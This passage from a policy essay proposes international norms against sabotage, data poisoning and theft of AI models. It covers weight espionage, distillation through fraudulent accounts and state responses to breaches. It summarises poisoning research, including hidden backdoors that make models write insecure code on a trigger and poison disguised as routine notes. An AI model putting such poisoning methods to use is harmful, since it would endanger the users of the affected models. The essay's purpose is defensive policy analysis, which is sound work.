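Carnegie's wording leaves a gap because it protects data that belongs to an institution. A comment that an attacker posts on someone else's website is not the lab's data at the time. The argument that restraint serves a state's own interests is also weaker for AI. A banking crisis crosses borders, and the United States reportedly held back from cyberattacks on Saddam Hussein's financial systems. Poisoned data on the public web could also reach the attacker's own labs, but poison in one lab's private data might affect only that lab's models.

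According to *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, the UN working group that ended in 2025 agreed that AI security is important and that training data needs specific consideration. The United States and Israel opposed going into detail. A drafter could keep the new text short by borrowing the phrase "harmful hidden functions" from the existing UN norm on supply chains.

### Why the law of war applies too late

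Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that the law of war does not cover data poisoning carried out before a conflict, even if it causes harm during the conflict. That law applies only once an armed conflict exists, but states have most reason to poison data earlier, while a future enemy is still training its models. Peacetime law may not cover such poisoning either, for the reasons given by Kurosaki and by Corn and Jensen.

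White proposes the Martens Clause as a remedy. The clause has been part of the law of war since 1899, and it says that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people where treaties have no specific rule. White would use it to ask whether an attacker could foresee harm to civilians, how essential the affected systems are, and whether the damage is reversible.

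The usual view is that the Martens Clause belongs to the law of war and so has no force in peacetime. White wants to challenge that view but concedes that even a broader reading would not produce clear rules. The clause is therefore more useful to a drafter as guidance than as a legal basis. A voluntary norm can state that it applies in peace and in war, without waiting for lawyers to settle whether the clause does.

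That statement would also be useful in wartime. White thinks the law of war deals with poisoning fairly well, but Schmitt and Maurer were less confident in 2017. They found experts divided over whether data is an "object" that the law protects and whether corrupting it counts as an attack if no equipment stops working.

### Propaganda that models absorb

A government could publish thousands of false articles about a neighboring country, which labs might then collect as training data. In a similar case, Russian actors "groomed" chatbots to repeat propaganda by spreading fabricated articles, according to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*.

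Graf and colleagues tested how far such text can shift a model's preferences, using claims that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the claims made up 0.1 percent of the training text, their largest model preferred the promoted company in 71.5 percent of comparisons, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. After both models were trained further as assistants, the gap fell from 19 percentage points to less than 3. Hu and colleagues' backdoors lasted much better, perhaps because ordinary training examples seldom contain the trigger and so rarely correct the response to it. These were small models, and Graf and colleagues warn that propaganda could have more effect in languages with little text online.

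The clause should nevertheless leave propaganda out. Otherwise governments would have to agree on which claims are false, and some would use the norm to demand that foreign newspapers take down critical coverage. Users can also see propaganda's claims in a model's answers and dispute them, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. The test should be whether a document plants a hidden function. Its appearance does not settle this, because some of the poison in Hu and colleagues' experiment read like routine technical notes.

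Articles that a government writes only for web crawlers are a borderline case. They exploit the way labs collect data, much as poisoning does, but the result is still a visible claim. This test would allow them, which is a real drawback for countries that are frequent targets of propaganda. A wider ban would not fully protect those countries either, since a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false article without having trained on it.

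### Publishers who corrupt their own pages

A newspaper might show crawlers a garbled version of its articles so that labs cannot profit from them. The commission's tampering norm applies to private groups as well as states, so copying it could make the newspaper's action a breach. A better clause would apply only to states and leave disputes between publishers and labs to national courts.

The danger to users is also smaller. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model's general quality falls as the corrupted share of its training text grows. One newspaper supplies a tiny share of that text, so it could probably reduce general quality only slightly, whereas a simple backdoor may need only a few hundred documents.

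A state news agency should be free to protect its archive the same way. But it would break the norm if its garbled pages also trained models to write insecure code when given a trigger. A government would also break the norm if it paid a private publisher to do this. Owning the website would not excuse either act, because it would put the model's users at risk.

### Military data that civilians reuse

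An army collects satellite images to train a model that recognizes vehicles. In peacetime, a rival secretly alters the images so that the model will overlook the rival's trucks. Two years later the army gives the images to a university, and a rescue service uses them to train a model that looks for vehicles stranded by floods. Because of the alterations, the rescue service's model misses some of the stranded vehicles.

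Schmitt and Maurer would allow attacks on data that only the military relies on, such as the algorithms for paying soldiers. The satellite images met that test when the rival altered them. White objects that such data seldom stays within the military, because armies and civilians mix, share and reuse datasets. Whether the operation was a breach should depend on what the rival could have known. If the army regularly released old images, or had bought them from a company with civilian customers, the rival should have expected the harm. If the images were secret and their release was a surprise, it would be unreasonable to call the original operation a breach.

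Even then, the rival may be the only party that knows the images are dangerous. Guidance could recommend that it warn the rescue service once it learns of the reuse. Few governments would do so openly, since that would expose their operation, but an anonymous tip would be enough.

### Whether "civilian model" can be defined

The best way to define a civilian model is Carnegie's approach, which is based on who relies on the data and exempts only what the military alone uses. Ownership is a poor basis because a private company may build a model solely for an army, and a government may run one that answers questions about taxes. Capability is no better, since a model that summarizes medical records can also summarize intelligence reports.

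A model with both civilian and military users would count as civilian for this clause, because a backdoor in the shared weights would affect all of them. If an army made its own version of the model, a rival could poison that version without breaking the norm, but not the original. A model still in training would count as civilian if its developer intended to offer it to the public. Otherwise, the clause would not protect models during training, when poisoning is easiest.

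An army could try to shield a model by giving it a handful of civilian users. Guidance can discourage this by requiring that civilians actually depend on the model, though a foreign government will often be unable to check. In cases of doubt, it should treat the model as civilian. This definition is good enough for a political promise about poisoning. It does not decide whether a model or the building that houses it is a lawful target in war. A clause might read (the wording is the author's illustration):

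> In peace and in war, States should not conduct or knowingly support activity intended to plant harmful hidden functions in civilian AI models, including through data that developers are likely to collect. A civilian model is any model except one made only for, and used only by, armed forces or intelligence agencies. Planting such a function is a breach even if nobody triggers it. Publishing opinions or false claims, or making one's own pages useless for training, is not in itself a breach. A State that poisons military data remains responsible for foreseeable harm to civilian models.

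## Dealing with espionage, which states will not give up

The clauses on sabotage and poisoning would still allow a foreign intelligence service to enter a lab's network and copy the weights, as long as it did not damage or alter anything. Cyber norms usually do not forbid spying, a practice called the espionage exception. Drafters have to decide whether that exception should cover stolen weights, and what a spy may do with them afterward.

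### Why states keep spying outside norms

Every major power spies on the others, so few governments would believe a general promise to stop. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study by the European think tank Interface, describes political spying as an unfriendly but accepted part of relations between states. Interface thinks even malware that copies the medical records of a country's leader may not be irresponsible enough to require a firm response.

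Many lawyers also hold that international law does not prohibit espionage as such. The Tallinn Manual takes this view but adds that a spying operation is unlawful if any part of it breaks another rule of international law. An intelligence service that wrecked a computing cluster while copying model weights could therefore be acting unlawfully because of the damage. Kurosaki thinks the African Union and Austria are weakening the traditional view by treating unauthorized entry itself as a violation of sovereignty.

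Governments also value the warning that spying gives them. James Van de Velde, a former American arms control negotiator, argues in The Cipher Brief's *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests* that espionage is stabilizing because it reveals what an adversary can do and sometimes what it intends. A government that can read a rival lab's test results has less reason to assume the worst about the rival's progress. Supporters of MAIM count on spying to provide this reassurance.

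Van de Velde opposes cyber norms partly because he expects them to hamper American spying. He thinks the difference between a tool for espionage and one for attack is mostly a matter of intent and perspective. Russia could find an American spying tool on its networks and call it a breach of the norm, and he predicts that the State Department would then demand American compliance while Russia denied its own violations. He gives no example, but intelligence agencies are likely to share his worry, which is a reason to address espionage explicitly in the norm's text.

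### How stolen weights differ from stolen secrets

Spies mostly collect information about a rival, but a thief who copies weights obtains the capability itself. The lab still has its own copy and its service still works, so Kurosaki goes too far when he adds that the victim loses the capability. But the lab does lose its lead and any control over who uses the model.

The theft of a working product is not new either. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, recounts how the Chinese company Sinovel stole an American firm's software for controlling wind turbines in 2011, then sold turbines containing it to the United States. Weights are more like that software than like the plans for a fighter jet, which are of little use without a factory. A thief needs only enough chips to run the model. But unlike turbine software, a general-purpose model can do many jobs, including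 writing code for a bank or an army.

Stolen weights are also more dangerous to third parties than most other stolen secrets. If the thief loses control of the file, criminals in any country could strip out the model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. A stolen diplomatic cable may embarrass the government that wrote it, but it rarely gives strangers a new way to do harm.

Some lawyers would call an intrusion a violation of sovereignty only if it causes more than trivial harm. Kurosaki argues that a government's decision to put model weights under export controls for national security is evidence that losing them is not trivial. The argument was stronger before the United States rescinded its own controls on weights in 2025.

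Even so, stealing weights can serve the traditional purpose of espionage. A government that wants to know whether a rival's model could design a weapon or break into its own networks will learn more by testing a copy than by reading the lab's emails. Copying a model to study it is close to ordinary spying. Giving the copy to a company, or letting it spread, is much harder to defend as espionage, because neither helps the government learn about its rival.

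### One intrusion, several possible purposes

A lab that finds an intruder may not be able to tell which of these purposes the intruder had. In April and May 2016, three groups suspected of working from China entered the networks of four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them, according to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, saw no data leave the networks. The groups may have been looking for trade secrets, assessing what the firms could make, or keeping access for later.

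Interface considers it often impossible to tell whether an intruder plans disruption, especially since the goal can change during an operation. An intelligence service might enter a training network to watch for a breakthrough, find one, and then receive orders to stop the training run.

An intruder's tools are better evidence, and here Interface is more optimistic than Van de Velde. It lists signs of planned disruption, such as functions for wiping data, a design that makes those functions easy to add, and a way to activate the malware on many machines at once. These signs are imperfect, because an intruder with administrator access can delete files using the lab's own software. But they give a drafter something to regulate besides intent. The earlier rule on pre-positioning already takes this approach in its ban on planting disruptive code.

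### What the United States and China promised in 2015

The commitment that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015 is the best test of a norm that restricts some spying and tolerates the rest. According to *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai's brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, news reports that summer suggested the United States was ready to sanction Chinese companies and officials over cyber theft. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, so China sent a senior official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

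According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by cyber means, including trade secrets and similar private company data, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline.

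The promise depended on the purpose of the theft. By the American definition, Segal and Laskai explain, all states could be expected to hack for national security, but they should not hack private companies for commercial gain. Xi left out that condition when he spoke beside Obama. The interpreter's version, printed in Public Papers of the Presidents' *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), rules out all "online theft of intellectual properties", which would have included the plans of a fighter jet. But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains the same condition as the American text, so Xi was probably summarizing.

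Obama said at the news conference that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, so by his account he gave up nothing in making the promise. China later made similar promises to Australia, Canada and Britain and endorsed a similar G20 statement.

### Whether the promise reduced theft

FireEye's report, published nine months later, covered 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Of these intrusions, 182 were into American networks and the rest were in 25 other countries. According to Segal and Laskai's summary of the data, the count fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 percent in two years and cited American security executives and government advisers who said that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

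However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye attributes it to several causes. Xi was centralizing control of the military's hackers and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Security companies had publicly exposed Chinese operations, and the United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014. A further dip came just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity. American pressure is among these causes and also helped bring about the promise, so nobody can cleanly separate the promise's effect from that of the pressure.

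The counts are also a poor measure of compliance. FireEye could see only what its customers and investigations revealed, and hackers would have left fewer traces as they became more skilled. Its totals also include intrusions into government networks, most of which the promise allowed. China could have cut those intrusions while continuing to steal for its companies, or cut the theft while continuing to spy on governments.

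Two cases in FireEye's report show how difficult compliance was to judge. A group that broke into an American software company in 2012 came back in 2014 and packaged files on navigation projects, probably to take them. In early 2016 it returned and looked at files from one of those projects but took nothing, which might have been restraint. But between August 2015 and March 2016, another group collected data on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to take it. FireEye notes that navigation technology has both military and commercial uses, and that outsiders cannot classify such a theft without knowing who ended up using the data.

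American officials later accused China of going back to commercial theft. In November 2017 the Justice Department indicted three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, for hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which develops satellite positioning technology. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. According to Reuters, he also said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015 and that compliance was not black and white.

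Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return. Beijing may never have intended to stop, and may have used the promise to win diplomatic credit while moving the work from noisy military units to more skilled hackers in its civilian intelligence service. Or it may have honored the promise while relations were good and dropped it when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. Attacks on other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia, rose in 2015 as those on the United States fell, which fits the second explanation better but does not rule out the first.

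The promise probably helped for two or three years, as one part of a larger bargain backed by a threat of sanctions. It did not stop theft, but it gave American officials a specific text to cite when they accused China, which had published the same text in its own name.

### Why a commercial test fits AI labs badly

The 2015 promise would clearly apply if an intelligence service stole a lab's weights and promptly gave them to a domestic competitor. But the same frontier model is often useful to an army, an intelligence agency and a software company. Segal and Laskai thought the promise might not protect defense contractors or makers of technology with both civilian and military uses, because a thief could claim a national security motive. Any state that stole a frontier model could make that claim, often truthfully.

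Some proposals to protect frontier labs may make it easier for states to justify spying on them. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) compares the labs to private nuclear facilities and proposes treating the riskiest models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. That may be sensible security policy, but once Washington classifies a model as a state secret, Beijing can reply that governments have always tried to steal one another's state secrets.

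A mutual ban on stealing weights would also require China to give up more than the United States, because American labs keep their best weights private while many Chinese labs publish theirs. Beijing might want something in return, such as the clause on sabotage, which would restrict operations that some American lawyers consider lawful.

### Five drafting options

A flat ban on stealing weights would be the simplest rule, but agencies that want to test a rival's model would ignore it, and the victim might never notice the theft. The table compares five less ambitious options.

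| Option | What it means for stolen weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing about espionage | Copying remains outside the norm | An attacker can call a failed sabotage operation spying |
| Make an express exception for espionage | The norm openly tolerates copying | Many states would refuse to endorse it |
| Ban theft for commercial gain | Copying is a breach if companies are meant to benefit | Purpose is hard to prove |
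| Ban damage while spying | Copying is tolerated if it harms no systems | The thief can use the copy freely |
| Ban releasing or passing on stolen weights | Copying is tolerated, but sharing is not | Private transfers are hard to detect |

Leaving espionage out of the text is easiest to negotiate, since no government has to admit that it spies or accept that others may. The UN infrastructure norm does not mention espionage. But intelligence agencies would worry, as Van de Velde does, that foreign governments could treat every spying tool as a breach. An express exception for espionage would reassure the agencies but offend the African Union's members, and saboteurs could also use it as an excuse. A sentence stating that the text neither forbids nor endorses espionage would avoid most of these problems and let each government keep its view of the law.

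The commercial ban is worth including despite its weaknesses, because the United States and China have already accepted its wording, but it should not be the only protection for model weights.

A duty to do no damage while spying is more useful, since it applies whatever the spy was looking for. The sabotage clause already makes a state responsible for substantial harm it could have foreseen. Interface's work suggests more specific duties. It classes as irresponsible both self-spreading malware without a reliable off switch and leaving access points that others can find. After the discovery of the Chinese campaign known as Hafnium, hidden entry points appeared on large numbers of vulnerable systems, and criminals could use them too. At a lab, such an opening could let a criminal gang copy the weights after the original spy had left. The norm can call for an intelligence service to close its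 access when it has finished, but not to give up access that it still uses for warning. Because the service would keep that access, the risk of a sudden switch to sabotage would be largely unchanged.

The fifth option would let a government keep a stolen model for study but bar it from publishing the weights or passing them to companies, other states or armed groups. This addresses the spread of stolen weights, the harm that sets them apart from other secrets. A government would have selfish reasons to comply, because a model without safeguards could help criminals attack its own country's banks. Investigators would need to show who ended up with the model, but not why the government took it, which is the hardest question raised by the 2015 text.

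This test would restrict allied intelligence services, which often share what they collect. They could share their findings about a model but not the model itself. A government could also get around the rule by using the stolen model to write training data for a favored company, so the ban has to cover models built that way. It should also apply however the government obtained the weights, because a file from a bribed engineer is just as dangerous as one from a hacked server. The 2015 commitment covered only theft by cyber means, but *America's Endangered AI* describes foreign services that blackmail or seduce technology workers.

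Detection is the main weakness. If a thief published an unaltered copy, the lab could recognize it by comparing the weights with its own. If a foreign company used the copy privately, the lab might notice only that a competitor's product behaved suspiciously like its own, a similarity that has another common explanation.

### Distillation through paid access

In a method called distillation, a company sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the replies. The company never obtains the stronger model's weights, and the quality of the imitation depends on which questions it asked. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

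The 2026 dispute was about Chinese companies distilling American models against the owners' wishes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without attracting attention. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

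American agencies made similar accusations on September 8. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six firms, including Alibaba and the three that Anthropic had accused. It describes how they bought subscriptions in bulk, used gray-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them. Three weeks later, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026), OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale.

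The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but nobody has published figures that show this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic had by then blamed seven Chinese labs, but the disclosures do not measure how much distillation matters to China's AI industry as a whole. The accusers also have an interest in the answer, since the companies compete with one another and Washington wants to keep its lead.

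Anthropic's best argument for treating distillation like theft is that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign labs can supply them to armies and intelligence services. That danger is real, but a company can also create it by building a model without safeguards from scratch. Distillation also differs from stealing weights in ways that matter for a norm. The customer uses a service that the lab sells, even if under a false name. The lab can see the requests, limit them and close the accounts, but it has no such control over stolen weights.

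State responsibility is also a problem, because the agencies say the Chinese firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and awareness falls short of conducting or knowingly supporting the campaigns. Xi told Obama in 2015 that he could not guarantee the behavior of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this but expected each government to act when it learned of an offense. China's list of outcomes from that visit has a broader sentence, under which neither states nor companies should use "illegal methods" to turn technology into commercial benefits. National courts would have to decide whether a false account is illegal or merely breaks a provider's terms.

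Including distillation could also make conflict more likely. *America's Endangered AI* proposes that the US government declare large-scale theft of AI intellectual property a "strategic attack", with responses that could include disrupting an adversary's infrastructure. It lists querying a model as a possible but difficult way to steal its weights. If distillation were also treated as such theft, a government could claim the right to disable a data center because a company had sent a chatbot a large number of queries.

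Distillation is therefore better left to contracts, courts and trade policy. Stolen accounts are different, since a government that breaks into a customer's account to reach a model is hacking, and the ordinary rules on espionage should apply. A clause might read (the wording is the author's illustration):

> This text neither forbids nor endorses espionage. A State that enters a protected facility's network to collect information should not use self-spreading code it cannot stop, and should close the access it opened once it has finished. States should not steal model weights to give companies a competitive advantage. A State that holds stolen weights, however it obtained them, should not publish them or pass them to anyone except their developer or its own armed forces and intelligence agencies. The same applies to models built from stolen weights or trained on their output. This text does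 not cover training a model on answers from a service open to customers, even if doing so breaks the provider's terms.

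## Providing for a response when the norm is broken

A state that published stolen weights would break the clause above, but it might not break any law. If it did not, the victim would have fewer options, because some responses are lawful only after a violation of international law. The norm's wording cannot change this, but it can make it easier for other governments to take the victim's side.

### What each response requires

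The mildest responses, such as expelling diplomats, are unfriendly but break no legal obligation. Lawyers call these acts retorsion. Most sanctions also qualify, although one that broke a trade treaty would need a further justification.

| Response | What has to come first | What the victim may do |
|---|---|---|
| Protest or public attribution | No legal requirement | Complain in private or name the state responsible |
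| Retorsion | No legal requirement | Impose sanctions, expel diplomats, end cooperation |
| Indictment | A crime under the victim's own law | Charge named people or companies |
| Countermeasures | A breach of international law by the state they target | Take otherwise unlawful steps, without force |
| Plea of necessity | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | Take the only step that can avert the peril |
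| Self-defense | An armed attack | Use necessary and proportionate force |

The rules on countermeasures come from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The victim should first call on the other state to stop, then announce its response and offer to negotiate, unless it must act urgently to protect its rights. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. It may aim only to make the other state meet its obligations, not to punish it. For example, a government whose power grid is under unlawful attack from abroad might break into the attacker's servers, disable them, and withdraw once the attack stops.

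Breaking into those servers might itself be unlawful, and only an earlier unlawful act by the other state would excuse it. If that state has broken only a voluntary norm, the victim would be the first to violate the law. Even when an act breaches both the norm and the law, as burning down a data center would, the right to take countermeasures comes from the law.

A plea of necessity doesn't depend on another state's wrongdoing, so a government could make one without knowing who attacked. Kurosaki considers the plea narrow and contested, and thinks a hidden compromise is unlikely to count as a grave and imminent peril. The plea suits theft even less. A government that deleted one stolen copy of a model could seldom show that it had removed the danger, because the thief might have others.

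Self-defense is even harder to justify in response to theft, since copying a file is not an armed attack. Sabotage that killed a data center's staff might be one. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defense, while most governments reserve that right for the gravest uses of force. The United States could therefore claim self-defense after destructive sabotage that its allies would not call an armed attack.

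### How certain the victim has to be

To hold a state legally responsible, the victim has to connect the intrusion to that state's agencies, or to hackers acting on its instructions or under its control. Tracing it to a computer in the country is not enough. International law has no agreed standard of proof, and Britain and the United States deny any general duty to publish their evidence. Under one of the eleven UN norms, however, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including its wider context, and the UN experts added that governments should substantiate their accusations.

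A mistaken protest causes embarrassment, but a government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state has itself broken the law, even if it acted in good faith. So it makes sense to demand more certainty for harsher responses. Governments can encourage this by agreeing, as part of the norm, to state how confident they are when they accuse someone.

### Why allies need a joint finding

Allies can impose sanctions in parallel, but to go further as a group they would need to agree that the intrusion was unlawful. Kurosaki gives the example of AUKUS, the defense partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. In April 2023 Britain hosted the partnership's first AI trial, which linked the three countries' drones and retrained their AI models in flight. If a rival had copied or corrupted the training data, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling the intrusion a violation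 of sovereignty, and therefore no clear basis for taking countermeasures on that ground.

In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the three AUKUS members, Canada and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI was changing cyber operations within months. According to Kurosaki, they did not discuss the legal basis for responding to attacks on AI infrastructure. States might have narrowed their differences in a group on international law within the UN's Global Mechanism, but the United States opposed creating one.

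Even a joint finding would not settle how allies may respond. Estonia has argued that states may take countermeasures on behalf of an injured ally, while France has rejected the idea, so an ally that agreed the attack was unlawful might still have to limit itself to sanctions.

Governments can more easily agree that a state broke the norm, because they need to agree only on the facts and on what was promised. Western governments did something similar in July 2021, when they responded together to the Hafnium intrusions. The United States and Britain blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The European Union said only that the activity came from Chinese territory, and it urged China to follow the UN norms. A specific norm on AI labs would give such a group a shared text to cite, even if its members disagreed about sovereignty.

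### A proposed American deterrence strategy

A government can also decide before an attack how it would respond. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research and policy agenda that includes a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of American AI. Most of the lead researchers work at RAND or Irregular, a company that tests AI labs' security.

The team invited 30 experts to preliminary interviews and spoke to five of them. It then held a workshop with seven participants from industry, four from government and three from civil society, who added ideas and rated each project's importance from one to five. The researchers converted the ratings to a steeper scale, on which a five counted as 100 points, a four as ten, a three as one, a two as zero and a one as minus ten. The deterrence strategy came first with an average of 46.89, just ahead of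 sharing intelligence about threats with the labs, at 46.75.

That lead is too small to mean much. The published averages imply that nine people rated the strategy and four gave it a five. On the original scale their average would be 4.0, compared with about 4.3 for intelligence sharing, so the strategy ranks first because of the conversion. The participants also disagreed about it more than about most of the 68 projects. Its score for cost-effectiveness, which divides importance by the effort required and the amount of similar work under way, was only 0.18, compared with 2.29 for the leading project. The exercise is fair evidence that several specialists consider the strategy very important, but poor evidence that it is more important than the other projects.

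The explanation of why the strategy matters comes from the specialists who wrote that part of the paper, not from the workshop's discussion. They argue that private companies own most frontier models and that Washington has never said how it would respond to an attack on them. A rival may therefore conclude that it can steal or sabotage the models and face only consequences it can accept. If Washington then reacts harshly, it risks escalation without having had the deterrent benefit of a warning.

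Their strategy has two parts. A detailed, largely classified internal plan would guide American agencies in matching responses to different acts, such as stealing weights, sabotaging infrastructure, tampering with suppliers or coercing a lab's employees. A short public statement would warn rivals that such acts have consequences, without attaching a fixed penalty to each. The specialists mention sanctions and diplomatic measures as possible responses. No American office has the job of writing the plan, which would need agreement among the State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House.

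The split is sensible. A rival that knew the exact penalty for copying weights could decide the model was worth the penalty, and a president who had promised a specific response might have to choose between escalating and backing down. But a vague warning works only if the rival believes it. Gekker and colleagues think the United States usually identifies the source of major cyber operations but finds it harder to prove the case in public, which makes it easier for the accused to deny responsibility. They also warn that naming AI assets as strategic could draw attention to their value and their weakness.

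A norm could strengthen the public half of the strategy by letting the United States present its threat of punishment as enforcement of a promise the other state has also made. Without a norm, it would be threatening to punish acts that it has never clearly called wrong and that its own agencies may commit abroad. Under the norm, China could issue the same warning about Chinese labs, and if the US government would object to that, it has reason to doubt its draft.

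### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The closest thing to an allied position on protecting AI is Pax Silica, an American initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to data centers. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF, records seven signatories at the launch in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026.

Kurosaki describes the *Pax Silica Declaration* as a commitment to guard important technologies and facilities against "undue access, influence, or control". The text is much weaker. Signatories "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing "our respective policies" for that purpose. Each government therefore keeps its own policy, and none promises to help another after an attack. The rest of the text mostly concerns investment, trusted suppliers and unfair trade practices. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise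 of Pax Silica*, defends the initiative but reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

Ten members went further on November 15, 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the declaration says sensitive technologies include those whose theft could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage. The signatories also recognize that disrupting or degrading critical infrastructure, or exposing the data that flows through it, could do serious harm. These descriptions fit stolen weights and a sabotaged data center well. The signatories call protection "a shared endeavour" and plan five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

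This is still a promise to cooperate in defense. The declaration has no equivalent of a mutual defense clause, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it creates no treaty-like obligations. The ten countries include Britain, Japan and the United States, which disagree about when an intrusion violates sovereignty, so the phrase "shared endeavour" does not mean that the signatories agree on the law. China has not signed, and the signatories do not promise not to target Chinese labs.

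The new working group could still help by agreeing in advance how members will exchange evidence and decide whether to support an accusation. More governments may soon take part. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign the following week.

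### A theft with an uncertain culprit

Suppose an American lab discovers that someone copied the weights of its best model three weeks ago. The intruder used a contractor's account and damaged nothing. Some of the intruder's tools resemble those of a foreign intelligence service, but criminals have used them too. American analysts conclude with moderate confidence that the service was responsible, by which they mean that the evidence is plausible and credibly sourced but not well corroborated.

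The lab's first job is to find and close the intruder's remaining access, because an early accusation would prompt the intruder to hide it. Meanwhile, the American government can send technical details to other labs and to allies without naming a suspect. Sharing these details may prevent a second theft and produce the missing evidence, but it does not punish the thief.

Next, American diplomats can privately approach the suspected government to describe the theft, ask for an investigation, and warn against publishing the weights or passing them on. The other government may help find the thief if it was not responsible. Even if it was, the warning may discourage the most dangerous use of the weights. The diplomats will have to reveal some of what investigators know, but this is a smaller drawback than a public accusation would bring.

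Going public is defensible at this level of confidence if the United States says "probably" and explains why. It would be wise to ask allies for their own analysis first, since five governments repeating one American judgment add little to the evidence. An indictment should wait, because moderate confidence that an intelligence service was involved gives prosecutors almost no basis for deciding which of its officers to charge. Broad sanctions against the suspected state would also be premature.

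Countermeasures fail for two reasons. The theft was probably lawful under the US government's own view of the law, and the evidence is too weak to risk punishing an innocent state. Austria treats this kind of intrusion as a violation of sovereignty, so an Austrian lab's government could overcome the first problem but not the second. The copying is also finished, so a countermeasure could only press the thief to delete the file or make amends, and nobody could verify that every copy was gone.

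Two months later, a company in the suspected state publishes a model, and the lab finds that the weights are identical to its own. This doesn't identify the hacker, since the company could have bought the file from criminals. But the United States can now prove that the company published stolen weights, and can sanction it for that. It can also ask the company's government to act, and a refusal to investigate would make the original suspicion more credible. If the government turns out to have supplied the file, it has broken the norm, whatever its reason for taking the model. The ban on passing on stolen weights is most useful in a case like this, because it gives the victim something to prove other than who carried out the intrusion.

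### Deterring attacks on AI and deterring AI by attacks

Gekker and colleagues propose threatening a state that attacks an AI lab. Under MAIM, a state would threaten the lab or its government because of what the lab is building. A government could avoid the first threat by leaving other countries' labs alone, but MAIM could make it a target even if it has never hacked anyone.

The two policies can still lead to the same act. If a state responded to the sabotage of its own training run by disabling a rival's, it would be deterring attacks on AI, but the damage would look just like MAIM. Such retaliation would also give other states an excuse to slow a competitor, since they could claim to be responding to an intrusion that outsiders cannot verify. *America's Endangered AI* suggests disrupting an adversary's infrastructure in response to large-scale theft, which carries some of the same risk.

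The norm should therefore rule out retaliation against protected AI facilities and civilian models. This has a price, because a reply in kind may be the threat that a rival takes most seriously, and international law might sometimes permit it as a countermeasure. But the victim would keep sanctions, indictments and lawful countermeasures against other targets. Poisoning a model in return would be especially hard to justify, because it would mainly harm the model's users. A clause might read (the wording is the author's illustration):

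> A State that suspects a breach of this text should raise it privately first, unless delay would cause serious harm. The other State should answer promptly, preserve evidence and help to stop the spread of stolen weights. A State that makes a public accusation should say how confident it is and give what evidence it can. Other States may support the accusation on their own legal grounds. A breach of this text does not in itself justify acts that international law forbids. States should not retaliate by sabotaging protected AI facilities or poisoning civilian models. Nothing in this text affects the right of self-defense.

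## Attacks on data centers in the wars of 2026

The clause above would discourage states from answering one attack on an AI facility with another. After Russia bombed Ukrainian data centers, Ukraine retaliated in October 2026 with drone strikes on Russian ones, including some that train AI models. Iran had hit three Amazon data centers in March. These were physical attacks in open wars, while the proposed norm concerns cyber operations. But they are the best public evidence of how much restraint states show toward data centers during war.

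### Iran's strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

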